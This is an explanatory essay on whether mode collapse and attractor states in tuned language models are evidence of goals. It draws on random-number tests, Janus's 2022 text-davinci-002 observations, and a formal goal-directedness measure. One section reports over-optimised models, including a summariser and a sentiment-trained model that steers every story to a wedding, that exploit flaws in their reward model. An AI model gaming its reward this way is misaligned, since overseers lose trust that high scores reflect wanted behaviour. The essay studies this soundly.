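# Low output entropy and attractor states as evidence of goals in language models

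## What entropy, attractors and goals mean for a language model

Chat assistants run on tuned language models, which often give nearly the same answer every time even when many answers would do. For example, Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random whole number and calculated the exact probability of each reply. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the tuned version of gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google, gives 17 with probability 0.9996, so a user would expect a different number only about once in 2,500 tries. Before tuning, the same model gives 17 slightly less often than a fair draw would.

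The general pattern has led some researchers to suspect that the tuned model has something like a goal, though hardly anyone would say that it wants the number 17. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, took a model's unexplained confidence and the "attractors" in its text as grounds for suspecting that training on outcomes had shaped it. If that inference is sound, repetition could be a sign of a system that steers towards something. It could also be a habit with no goal behind it. Telling the two apart takes some care over what "entropy", "attractor" and "goal" mean.

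### From probabilities to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. In practice the units are tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. A separate program samples a token, which means picking one at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again.

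The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and of stopping after the last one. Suppose a model writes 17 as two tokens. If "1" has probability 0.4, "7" has probability 0.5 after "1", and stopping after "7" has probability 0.9, the answer 17 has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. Ansari computed the probabilities of the replies this way, so his figures have no sampling error.

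Temperature is a setting of the sampling program. The network produces a raw score z for each token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by the rule

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. Take four options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Lowering T to 0.5 turns them into about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, while raising it to 2 gives 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. As T approaches zero the likeliest token wins every time.

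### From base model to tuned model

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, most of it from the web. Where different tokens could come next, the model predicts best by giving each one a probability that matches how often it occurs there. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls all later training "post-training". Developers usually combine several post-training methods.

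The simplest method is imitation. People or other models write good answers to a set of requests, and developers train the base model to predict those answers token by token, much as it learned to predict web pages.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Lambert describes RLHF as one of a family of preference methods, some of which skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

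Other rewards don't depend on human taste. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result serves as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the practice of reinforcement learning, recommends Lambert's book for understanding how RLHF led to these checkable rewards.

A favourite answer is uncertain evidence that a model was trained with a reward. A reward selects winning answers while imitation only copies, but a model tuned by imitation alone can still have a favourite. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared versions of one base model, Llama-3.1, tuned by imitation, by preferences, and by a full recipe that included reinforcement learning. Asked for a number from 0 to 10, all of them favoured 7, though the version tuned by imitation alone came closest to choosing evenly. The base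 model already mildly favoured 7, whereas gemma's base model did not already favour 17, so tuning can evidently strengthen an existing preference or create a new one.

### Entropy and mode collapse

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is. The formula is

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

where the sum runs over all the options and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely; for four options the maximum is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

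| Probabilities | Sum of the terms −p ln p | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.285 + 0.150 | 1.14 nats |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.030 + 0.046 + 0.046 + 0.046 | 0.17 nats |

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy, which is 3.1 for the upper row and 1.2 for the lower. The maximum entropy for a choice among 30 numbers is 3.40 nats. Ansari measured 3.35 nats for gemma-3-4b before tuning and about 0.003 after. That is an extreme case. The tuned model had lower entropy than the base model in all 15 pairs he could compare, but for SmolLM2-1.7B the drop was only from 3.34 to 3.19.

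Low entropy is often desirable. A model asked for the capital of France should put nearly all its probability on one answer. In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers or patterns even though many would be acceptable. The writer Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, describes it as a loss of diversity that follows post-training, visible in models that drift into rhyme when asked for unrhymed verse.

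Gwern adds that temperature becomes useless on a collapsed model because the distribution is the same at every setting. That is exactly true only when one option has all the probability, though the practical point is fair. Doubling the temperature on the lower row of the table still leaves the most likely option with a probability of 0.77. Reducing that to 0.5 requires a temperature above 4, which, in a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, would make nonsense more likely along with the sensible alternatives.

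Temperature also shows that entropy alone is weak evidence about goals. At temperature zero, even a base model will give the same number on every request, although what it has learned is unchanged and the sampling setting hasn't given it a goal. This objection doesn't apply to Ansari's result, because he measured at temperature 1 and cut off no unlikely tokens. Tuning did change the model, but what that change amounts to is a separate question.

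### Attractors

Entropy describes how uncertain a single draw from a model's output distribution is. Attractors appear when a system's output becomes its next input, which happens when a model continues its own text or two models talk to each other.

The word "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies a set of states and a rule that turns each state into the next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) set out the standard vocabulary in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and a limit cycle is a closed loop of states that recurs. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it, and the system still returns to the attractor after a small push within the basin. In generated text, an attractor is a state or pattern that the text returns to from many starting points and after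 disturbances. A phrase that appears often counts as an attractor only once someone has varied the start or disturbed the text and seen the phrase come back.

Wang and colleagues had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The wording tended to alternate between two versions. Given a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini switched between calling it a "safeguard" that prevents something and a "protection" that stops it. The alternation continued when the researchers randomly changed the prompt and when they rotated among four different models. Part of the regularity may come from the procedure, since the researchers carried forward the most likely of ten candidates at each round. But their explanation doesn't require a goal. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model that does each step as asked can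 easily end up going back and forth.

Philosophers faced the same problem long before language models. One tradition held that a system has a goal if it reaches some state from many starting points (plasticity) and makes up for disturbances on the way (persistence). Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* offers a marble in a bowl as a counterexample. The marble settles at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and returns there if flicked. It passes both tests because of gravity and the curve of the bowl, yet it contains no representation of the bottom and is not trying to get there.

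Defenders of the tradition tried to repair it by requiring more complicated systems, such as ones with two independent restoring forces. Bedau replies with the example of a pendulum whose steel bob hangs over a magnet. Gravity and magnetism both pull it back to rest, but it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum. He concludes that no purely descriptive condition of this kind is adequate and that the notion of a goal involves value.

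The philosophers Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors in an organism's interaction with its surroundings. But they require a system to do more than return to a state. It must start an action in relation to the goal, compensate or switch strategy when something interferes, and stop in a way that registers success or failure. A marble does none of this in the sense they intend, and the alternating paraphrases show no sign of it either.

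### Goals and outcomes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more usable test here. It characterises agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent by this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

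Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and the other way otherwise. Trying to go right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and trying to go left finds it with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants the cheese always tries to go right.

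A mouse seeking cheese in the right-hand square and a mouse with a fixed habit of turning right both turn right every time. Both have an entropy of zero, and we can't tell them apart however long we watch them under these conditions. If the ice changes so that a mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, and both mice learn this, the best way to reach the cheese in the same square is to head left. The mouse seeking cheese switches to heading left, again with an entropy of zero, while the mouse with the habit keeps turning right.

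A narrow distribution does not show why a system selects its outputs. A system is goal-directed if it selects outputs because of the outcomes they lead to, so that its outputs change when the route to the outcome changes. An outcome here is a state of affairs that an output helps to bring about, as distinct from the output itself. A model is a collapsed predictor if its output distribution is narrow but its outputs do not depend on what they bring about.

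If someone rewires a heater so that it cools, the thermostat carries on as before, so it fails the test for agency. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour is frozen once training ends. A tuned model might likewise say 17 because training favoured that answer, without now choosing it for its effects. But a language model also reads instructions, which can describe a change in how its actions lead to an outcome. It could therefore adapt without retraining, and an experiment can test whether it does.

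The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds in *True Believers* (1981) that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by treating it as a rational agent. We treat a chess computer this way when we expect it to avoid a move that loses a rook. Dennett uses the example of a lectern to answer the objection that anything would then qualify. We could say that the lectern stays put because it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world. This prediction is correct, but we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, so attributing a desire to it adds no predictive power.

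That requirement matters because, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out, every system with inputs and outputs can be described as if it pursued a goal. The paper argues that deciding which of these descriptions are meaningful takes a further standard, such as usefulness. MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turns Dennett's idea into a formal score.

By Dennett's standard, saying that gemma-3-4b "wants to say 17" explains about as little as saying that a lectern wants to stay put. Attributing a goal to the model should let us predict something new. Suppose the request explained that a program will add 1 to the reply before recording it. A model that aimed to get 17 recorded would answer 16, while a model whose predictions had collapsed onto 17 would most likely still answer 17. One such switch would prove little, because any change of wording can shift the probabilities,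 but switches in the right direction across many different setups would be hard to explain as habit.

Narrow outputs can even make a model worse at the task it is given. West and Potts had models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the probability of each move and played the best counter to the likeliest one, so the only defence was to be unpredictable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model lost 49 per cent of its rounds, while Meta's tuned version lost 67 per cent and in some rounds was almost certain to make one particular move. A player trying to win would have been less predictable if it understood how its opponent played. The models were given only the game and the earlier rounds, so the losses could also be due to a poor understanding of the opponent.

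## The 2022 observations that suggested an agent

Much of the suspicion that narrow output reveals a goal comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Janus that Conjecture published on 8 November 2022. Janus had been comparing two models that OpenAI offered to developers, the original GPT-3 base model (davinci) and a model OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions (text-davinci-002). Janus called the post an "infodump" and held back the sections on hypotheses and proposed experiments. The published post records what Janus and a few collaborators saw, with many screenshots but hardly any counts.

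### Bugs, a lawyer's story and the number 97

When Janus, a researcher at Conjecture, asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model kept giving much the same reply, that there is no one answer. Tokens in these replies often had a probability above 99 per cent. The question "are AIs real?" produced almost the same template. Janus first supposed that OpenAI's tuning data contained many tactful answers to controversial questions, and that the model had applied the same pattern to a silly one.

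The example is less extreme than it looks. The model became nearly certain only after its reply had begun. A reader who checked the probabilities of the opening words found 38 per cent for "Yes", 36 per cent for "There", which usually led to the hedge, and 12 per cent for the start of "Bugs are real". The entropy of the opening was therefore at least 1.26 nats, about the same as a choice between three or four equally likely options. In Janus's own plot, for a slightly different prompt, the hedge had a probability of just over half. It is still odd for a model to hedge about a third of the time on whether bugs are real. When the reader added a request to answer clearly and concisely, the probability of a straight answer rose above 95 per cent.

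Janus became more interested after trying to generate a story with text-davinci-002 in the clipped style of the 4chan forum. The narrator is an attorney whom LaMDA, a Google language model, has hired through Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had publicly said that LaMDA was sentient. The narrator repeatedly left, ending the story soon after it began. Restarting from a slightly later line gave much the same endings, except that the Google employee was now usually "disappointed" or "relieved", and once "crestfallen".

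Stories like this must have been rare in OpenAI's tuning data, so Janus doubted that the model had memorised the ending. The narrowness seemed to have spread to material that the tuning had never covered. Janus took this as a sign that tuning had changed how the model worked, not just taught it a set of replies.

When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the tuned model put far more on 97 than on any other number. This raised the same difficulty, since it is hard to see why anyone would reward a model for saying 97. Small changes of wording usually left the tuned model's most likely number unchanged. Quite different prompts often changed it, and it was most often 97, 33 or 42, with a probability anywhere from about 10 to 70 per cent. Apart from 42, which often ranked first in both models, the tuned model's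 ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's.

People are bad at inventing random numbers, so an accurate imitation of a person might also favour some numbers. Janus therefore wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. The tuned model favoured the highest number. A reader who repeated the test with a six-sided die found a probability of more than 73 per cent for a six.

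One prompt, which looked like a Python interpreter session printing a random number, produced a fairly flat distribution, and text-davinci-002 came closer to an even spread than davinci did. This flatness mostly disappeared when Janus put the same code inside a chat. The preference for 97 lapsed in the Python session, as a habit specific to question-and-answer text would. If the model had been steering towards getting 97 into the text, we would expect it to favour 97 in both settings. A goal might apply only in conversation, but such a goal would be very hard to tell from a habit.

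### Raising the temperature

Several people suggested to Janus that tuning had merely lowered the model's effective temperature. If so, sampling at a temperature above 1 should reverse the effect. At 1.4, the replies about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9, they soon became incoherent, but they still stayed close to the template until the first nonsensical token.

Both things can happen at once. Suppose, for example, that the most likely token has a probability of 0.99, one sensible alternative has nearly all the rest, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens have a probability of one billionth each.

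| Temperature | Favourite | Sensible alternative | All nonsense together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

Nonsensical tokens together gain so much probability because there are so many of them. By the time the most likely token has lost half its probability, almost all of that half has gone to them, and the sensible alternative is still at 4 per cent.

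Janus drew the more general point from the failure that how strongly a model favors some tokens over others is itself information. A model should be nearly certain of the second half of a word and quite uncertain about what happens next in a story. Lowering the probability of every near-certain token would make the story less predictable but ruin the spelling. Reversing the change would therefore require knowing which certainties were warranted, and a single temperature setting can't encode that.

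### Edited replies that came back to the same ending

Janus found the model's behaviour over many steps more persuasive than any single distribution. In the main demonstration, text-davinci-002 answered a variant of the bugs question at temperature 0. The answer ended with "it is up to the individual to decide". Janus then changed some words partway through the answer and had the model continue from there.

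Swapping one word in the opening sentence changed the wording that followed but not the conclusion. A more drastic edit changed the second sentence to say that some people think bugs are real because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model's next words fitted this strange claim, but the reply ended with exactly the same sentence as before. The reply concluded that bugs are probably real only after several more edits, and even then the model gave its tokens high probability. Janus had found no attractors of this kind in the base model, even at low temperatures.

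Janus edited the text and found that the model returned to the same ending, which is good evidence of an attractor. But at least the one-word edit left the opening words, "There is no one answer to this question", in place. Text that opens this way tends to end by leaving the matter to the reader, whoever writes it, so the opening alone could have brought the ending back.

Readers of the post raised related doubts. One pointed out that the middle sentences never affected the last one. The model would have looked much more like it was pursuing a goal if it had supplied new reasons for the same conclusion whenever Janus removed the old ones. Another reader compared the replies to a wedding toast interrupted by an accusation of murder, and reported that the text became wholesome again afterward. The conventions of a genre can cause that return even if the model has no goal.

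The narrowness also depended heavily on the prompt. It was most common when the prompt was a question or an instruction, formats that OpenAI had presumably used in tuning, and when the model could repeat or lightly adapt earlier text. On other prompts, the tuned model's output varied almost as much as a base model's. In one case the narrowness had hidden an ability. The programmer Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3 what the letters of the alphabet look like, got reshuffled descriptions of rectangles and lines, and concluded that it had no idea. Janus suspected that text-davinci-002 was the cause. When Janus gave that model a few examples that each described a letter in a different way, its descriptions became fairly accurate.

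### Two over-optimised models

Conjecture's post also describes two models from OpenAI's research that had been trained with too much reinforcement learning. A reward model only approximates what people like. If a language model trains against it for long enough, it starts to produce text that scores well because of the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

In one case, OpenAI over-optimised a summarisation model against a reward model meant to predict which summaries people would prefer. Its summaries consistently followed one peculiar template, with errors such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise", and one ended with "pls halp". Nobody would choose these as good summaries for a model to imitate, so the template is much easier to explain as something the reward model scored too highly.

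Janus had heard about the other case from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. His team had accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a network that scored text for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's continuation ended up describing a wedding party. The story usually led to the wedding plausibly, but at least once the model wrote a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. All the prompts came from a collection of fiction, so it is unclear whether the effect extended to other kinds of prompt. Janus predicted when such section breaks should become more frequent, but as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI had not investigated further.

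Janus noticed that different prompts led text-davinci-002 to different attractors, while every story prompt led this model to a wedding. Janus suggested that a model may first acquire many separate attractors, which then merge as optimisation continues. A comparison of two differently trained models is weak evidence for that sequence.

### From narrow text to an agent

Janus thought of a base model as a simulator. The prompt fixes part of a situation and each sample fills in the rest differently, so two continuations of one story may differ on who the characters are and what has already happened. On prompts where text-davinci-002 collapsed, it gave almost no probability to most sensible continuations. Janus wrote that its behaviour on such prompts "resembles that of a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", and added, "I do not yet know the significance of this observation."

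Janus never set this out as a formal argument. The remarks in the post and in its later correction suggest one along these lines:

1. On many prompts, text-davinci-002 puts almost all its probability on one answer or ending where the base model spreads it over many.
2. Tuning has done more than lower the temperature, since heating does not restore the variety and edited text returns to the same ending.
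3. Training a model to predict text discourages confidence that the text does not justify.
4. Optimisation for outcomes is the best explanation of such narrowness. (This premise carries the weight.)
5. A model that training has optimised for outcomes will tend to select its outputs for the outcomes they lead to.

If all five premises hold, text-davinci-002 is probably goal-directed, at least on the prompts where it collapses. Without premise 4, the observations show only that the model produces a narrow range of outputs.

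Premise 3 is correct within limits. In prediction training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. Suppose all the numbers from 0 to 100 appeared equally often. A model that gave each a probability of 1/101 would have an average loss of ln 101, or 4.62 nats. A model that gave 97 a probability of 0.5 and divided the rest equally would have an average loss of 5.25 nats, so training would push it back towards an even spread. But this holds only because the numbers in the example vary. If 97 appears most of the time in the training text, a model that outputs 97 most of the time is predicting well.

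The word "outcome" is also somewhat ambiguous. Janus suspected "non-myopic outcome-supervision", meaning training that gives each token credit for how the whole text turns out. In that sense, the outcome is a finished text with a good score. Premise 5 requires more, because such training could, as with the thermostat, produce only habits that scored well in the past.

### The training method was not RLHF

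The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". On 19 November 2022, eleven days after publishing the post, Janus published a correction titled *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF on text-davinci-002. A side note on OpenAI's blog mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data. Janus had overlooked the note, as had dozens of people who discussed the model with Janus over several months.

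OpenAI published a fuller description soon afterwards. It had used a method it called FeedME, which trained the model to imitate answers written by people and model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. The next model, text-davinci-003, was the first in the series that OpenAI tuned with RLHF.

This was a problem for the inference. Janus said that the model's strange confidence and its attractors had been part of the reason for believing that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning. Janus had in effect applied premise 4 to a real case, inferred a particular kind of training from narrow output, and been wrong about the training.

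How wrong this was depends on where the highly rated samples came from. When a reader asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, he replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. The reader suggested that some of those earlier models might have been through RLHF and already had the attractors, in which case reinforcement learning created the behaviour and imitation only copied it. But Leike had not said how OpenAI trained the earlier models, and they may also have been trained by imitation.

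Janus thought that the shared feedback data supported the suspicion about outcomes. This has some merit, because keeping only the top-rated outputs selects by result. But the raters did the selecting. The model then learned to predict the selected answers, which it could do without representing anything about their effects. Premise 4 still holds after the correction only if "optimisation for outcomes" includes a person discarding the worse drafts, and in that sense it gives very little support to premise 5.

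Janus also pointed out that the summariser and the wedding model were trained with reinforcement learning, so the correction did not apply to them. The correction showed that at least one other method produces similar behaviour.

### The 2023 replication

The release of text-davinci-003 made a direct comparison possible. Arthur Conmy, whose work was also part of Conjecture's research, published his comparison in March 2023 as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. On Janus's original prompt, the preference for 97 did not recur in the RLHF model. Conmy also compared the models on four prompts, two from the original post and two that imitated a Python session and a command line. He found no consistent tendency for the base model to have the higher entropy. On one further prompt the base model's entropy was the lowest, but he conceded that this result was weak because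 text-davinci-002 was not replying with a number from 0 to 100.

Conmy also gave davinci the start of the lawyer's story, cut off before anyone mentions leaving, and sampled ten continuations at temperature 0.3. Somebody left within a few lines in six of them, three fell into endless repetition, and one did neither. So the ending that Janus had found so strange in the tuned model was also among the likely continuations for an untuned one, though a test at such a low temperature doesn't show how often davinci would produce it under ordinary sampling.

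Readers then objected that davinci was the wrong base model for the comparison, because OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on code-davinci-002, a later model with further pretraining. Janus had suspected this in a footnote to the original post, and had noticed that the random numbers code-davinci-002 produced were usually very similar to davinci's. Conmy added code-davinci-002 to his number tests and reported that little changed, except that he no longer had a case where the base model's entropy was by far the lowest. The story test still uses davinci as its base model. OpenAI was withdrawing access to code-davinci-002 that month, so outsiders had little chance to repeat the comparison with it.

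OpenAI's interface also did not report the probability of every token, so Conmy could give only a range for some entropies. He had tried only a handful of prompts and called his own conclusions "confident but not certain". He argued that RLHF might narrow a model less than imitation does, because the usual penalty in RLHF keeps the model's distribution close to the base model's, which limits how much the two can differ in entropy. Ordinary imitation has no such penalty. He acknowledged that this limit may be too loose to matter in practice, and after finishing the post he noted a report from OpenAI in which RLHF had made GPT-4 less well calibrated and lowered its entropy on test questions.

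Gwern was not persuaded, because reinforcement learning has a long history of collapsing onto a few behaviours and, in Gwern's experience, text-davinci-003 was much narrower than its predecessor at poetry. Gwern suspected the measurement was at fault, since next-token entropy can stay high even when every story ends in the same place. Conmy replied that he had not meant to say the mode-collapse results were wrong. Gwern concluded that Janus had probably identified a real phenomenon from examples that might not replicate. That seems fair, but it makes those particular examples weak evidence of an agent.

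### Christiano's two replies

Christiano, the source of the wedding story, also replied to the post, arguing mainly that OpenAI had wanted text-davinci-002 to do what the user asked as well as it could, rather than to sample from possible worlds. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true and the model gives it a probability of 80 per cent. A model that imitates the range of human answers might say "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" the rest. The model should instead say "probably" every time, because that is the useful reply. On this view, zero entropy can be what a well-behaved assistant should show.

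He accepted that this has drawbacks. Someone who wants to pick a favourite from several drafts needs the drafts to differ. He also expected that a model of this quality, unable to say "probably" consistently, would always say "yes", hiding the uncertainty from the user.

Random numbers are a special case because no single number is the best answer. Christiano attributed the failure to randomise to the RLHF reward, which depends only on the prompt and one completion. Under this reward, a reply of 97 is as good as a reply of 12, even if the last thousand replies were also 97. He thought a model might still learn to randomise properly eventually, but that this could take orders of magnitude more human labels. The same reasoning applies to FeedME, where raters also marked one output at a time. It explains why a favourite number can survive training, but not why that number was 97.

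His other suggestion was that tuning mainly teaches a model to stick to the answer it would give at temperature 0, since that answer is the most likely to be correct. On new prompts, tuning would then have much the same effect as scaling up all the logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities come. Multiplying every logit by k replaces each probability p(i) with one proportional to p(i)^k, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/k.

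Scaling up a model's logits can turn a weak preference into a strong one. Suppose a base model makes 42 three times as likely as each of the other 100 numbers, which gives 42 a probability of 2.9 per cent. Multiplying the logits by 4.2 raises that to about 50 per cent. The same multiplication would apply to every prompt, which would explain why outputs also narrowed on prompts that look nothing like the tuning data, a result that had puzzled Janus. The lawyer's story also fits this explanation fairly well, since the narrator usually left when davinci was sampled at temperature 0.3, which is equivalent to multiplying its logits by 3.3.

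Scaling can't be the whole explanation, because it never changes the order of the options. It would turn a base model's slight preference for 42 into a strong preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 preferred 97. The heating tests are also evidence against it. If tuning had multiplied the logits by k, sampling at a temperature of k would exactly reproduce the base model, and any lower temperature would give less random text than the base model's ordinary output. At 1.9, the tuned model produced word salad but still kept to its template. The word salad implies that k was below 1.9, but then the template should have broken down too.

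The edited replies are a further problem for the scaling explanation. Janus sampled them at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token, so scaling the logits has no effect. If the base model does not return to the same sentence at temperature 0, tuning must have changed which tokens rank first. Christiano did say that tuning does something slightly more sophisticated than scaling, and his point about best answers helps explain the return. A model that has learned one approved way to finish a balanced reply will go back to it after an interruption for the same reason it used that ending the first time. The approved ending is a poor answer to a question about bugs, which suggests that the model misapplied a habit from controversial questions.

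Christiano also had a simpler account of the weddings than Janus's idea of merging attractors. The sentiment network scored only the continuation, not how well it fit the request, and it probably classified weddings as positive with higher confidence than other happy events. A wedding would therefore score highest whatever the story. Human raters for text-davinci-002 judged whether an answer addressed the user's request, so the highest-rated answer depended on the request.

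The wedding model also gives premise 4 its strongest support, since training against a reward for the finished text did produce the attractor. But one anecdote about a section break isn't enough to tell why the model wrote it. The model might have selected the break because a new story was the quickest way to reach a wedding, or it might have learned section breaks as one more pattern that tended to come before a high score.

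## What a formal measure of goal-directedness says about low entropy

Nobody tested whether the wedding model inserted section breaks because they led to weddings. Such a test requires a measure of how strongly a system's choices suggest that it is pursuing an outcome. MacDermott and three co-authors proposed one in 2024, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. Because the predictions are probabilities, we can calculate how much low entropy contributes to the score.

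### How MEG works

MacDermott's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. Unlike the mouse on the ice, this one sees where the cheese is before it moves, and it never slips.

To calculate MEG, we first choose a decision, here which way to move, and a candidate goal. The goal is a utility function, which gives each possible result a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

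A mouse with this utility function would do best by always going towards the cheese, but if we expected only that, a clumsy mouse could never count as wanting cheese. For each average utility that a policy could attain, MEG therefore uses the most random policy that attains it. For an average utility of 0.6, that policy goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side. A mouse could also average 0.6 by always getting the cheese on the right and getting it 60 per cent of the time on the left, but then we would have to assume that it liked the right as well as cheese, which the most random policy doesn't require.

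For a single decision, these policies all follow one rule:

q(d | x) = exp(β · U(d, x)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, x))

Here d is the choice, x is what the system observes before choosing, and U(d, x) is the average utility of choosing d after observing x. This is the temperature rule again, with utility in place of the network's raw scores and β in place of 1/T. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the cheese side more reliably. At β = ln 2, the cheese side has weight 2 and the other side has weight 1/2, so the mouse chooses the cheese side with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8.

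Finally, we compare these predictions with what the system does:

MEG = max over q of E[ln q(d | x) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of options and E is the average over the situations and choices that the real system produces. The second term is the score for guessing evenly among the options. If the system makes several decisions, we add up their terms.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing assigns 0.5 to each direction, which gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 1, the logarithm is zero, and the score is 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

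Searching over β also means that the units of utility don't matter. With β fixed at 1, the prediction for the mouse that always gets the cheese would have an average logarithm of −0.13. Doubling the utilities would raise this to −0.018, even though the mouse behaves the same way. MEG gives the same score in both cases, because halving β cancels the doubling.

Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott defends this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and suggests giving its score a minus sign if we want to tell the two mice apart.

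### Why a high score needs low entropy

The "maximum entropy" in the name refers to the policies used for prediction. The entropy of the system itself works against the score. MacDermott doesn't state the limit in this form, but it follows from the definition in two steps. Write π for the system's real policy. No prediction q can do better on average than the true probabilities, so

E[ln q(d | x)] ≤ E[ln π(d | x)] = −H(d | x)

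where H(d | x) is the entropy of the choice once we know the situation, averaged over situations. Subtracting ln(1/n) from both sides gives

MEG ≤ ln n − H(d | x)

The mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.50 nats given the cheese's location, so it can score at most 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19, and it does score that. In general, a system falls short of its limit by the amount that the best goal-based prediction differs from its actual behaviour. A system therefore needs low entropy to get close to the maximum score, but it can have low entropy and still score zero.

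The entropy we measure depends on what we include in the situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid, reasoning in writing before each move. After the reasoning, the model's probability for its chosen move was close to 1. The researchers therefore ignored that probability and estimated the model's uncertainty by counting how often it made each move over repeated runs. If we treat the written reasoning as part of the situation, the model's choice of move has almost no entropy, even when its reasoning leads to different moves on different runs.

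The limit also doesn't mean that every system with a goal has low entropy. The best policy against West and Potts's rock-paper-scissors program was to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, and MEG gives any such evenly random policy a score of zero. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) mention the absent-minded driver, whose best policy is partly random because the driver can't remember which junctions they have passed. In both cases, a system may be pursuing its goal as well as it can while its choices give little evidence of this.

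### Low entropy with a score of zero

MacDermott calculates scores only for the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time and the mouse that always does. The other scores below are new calculations using the same formula, all in nats.

| Mouse | Entropy of its moves overall | Entropy given the cheese's place | MEG for the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
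| Goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes right is completely predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict it, because it goes towards the cheese only half the time. If we predict that it will do so with probability p, the average log probability we assign to its moves is ½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where it is −0.69, the same as for random guessing.

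The mouse that always goes towards the cheese looks random to anyone who sees only its moves, because it goes left as often as right. Once we know where the cheese is, its moves have no entropy. Similarly, a language model that answers factual questions correctly puts nearly all its probability on one answer to each question, but gives different answers to different questions. A model that gave the same hedge to every question would have low entropy both on each question and across questions, so it would be more like the mouse that always goes right.

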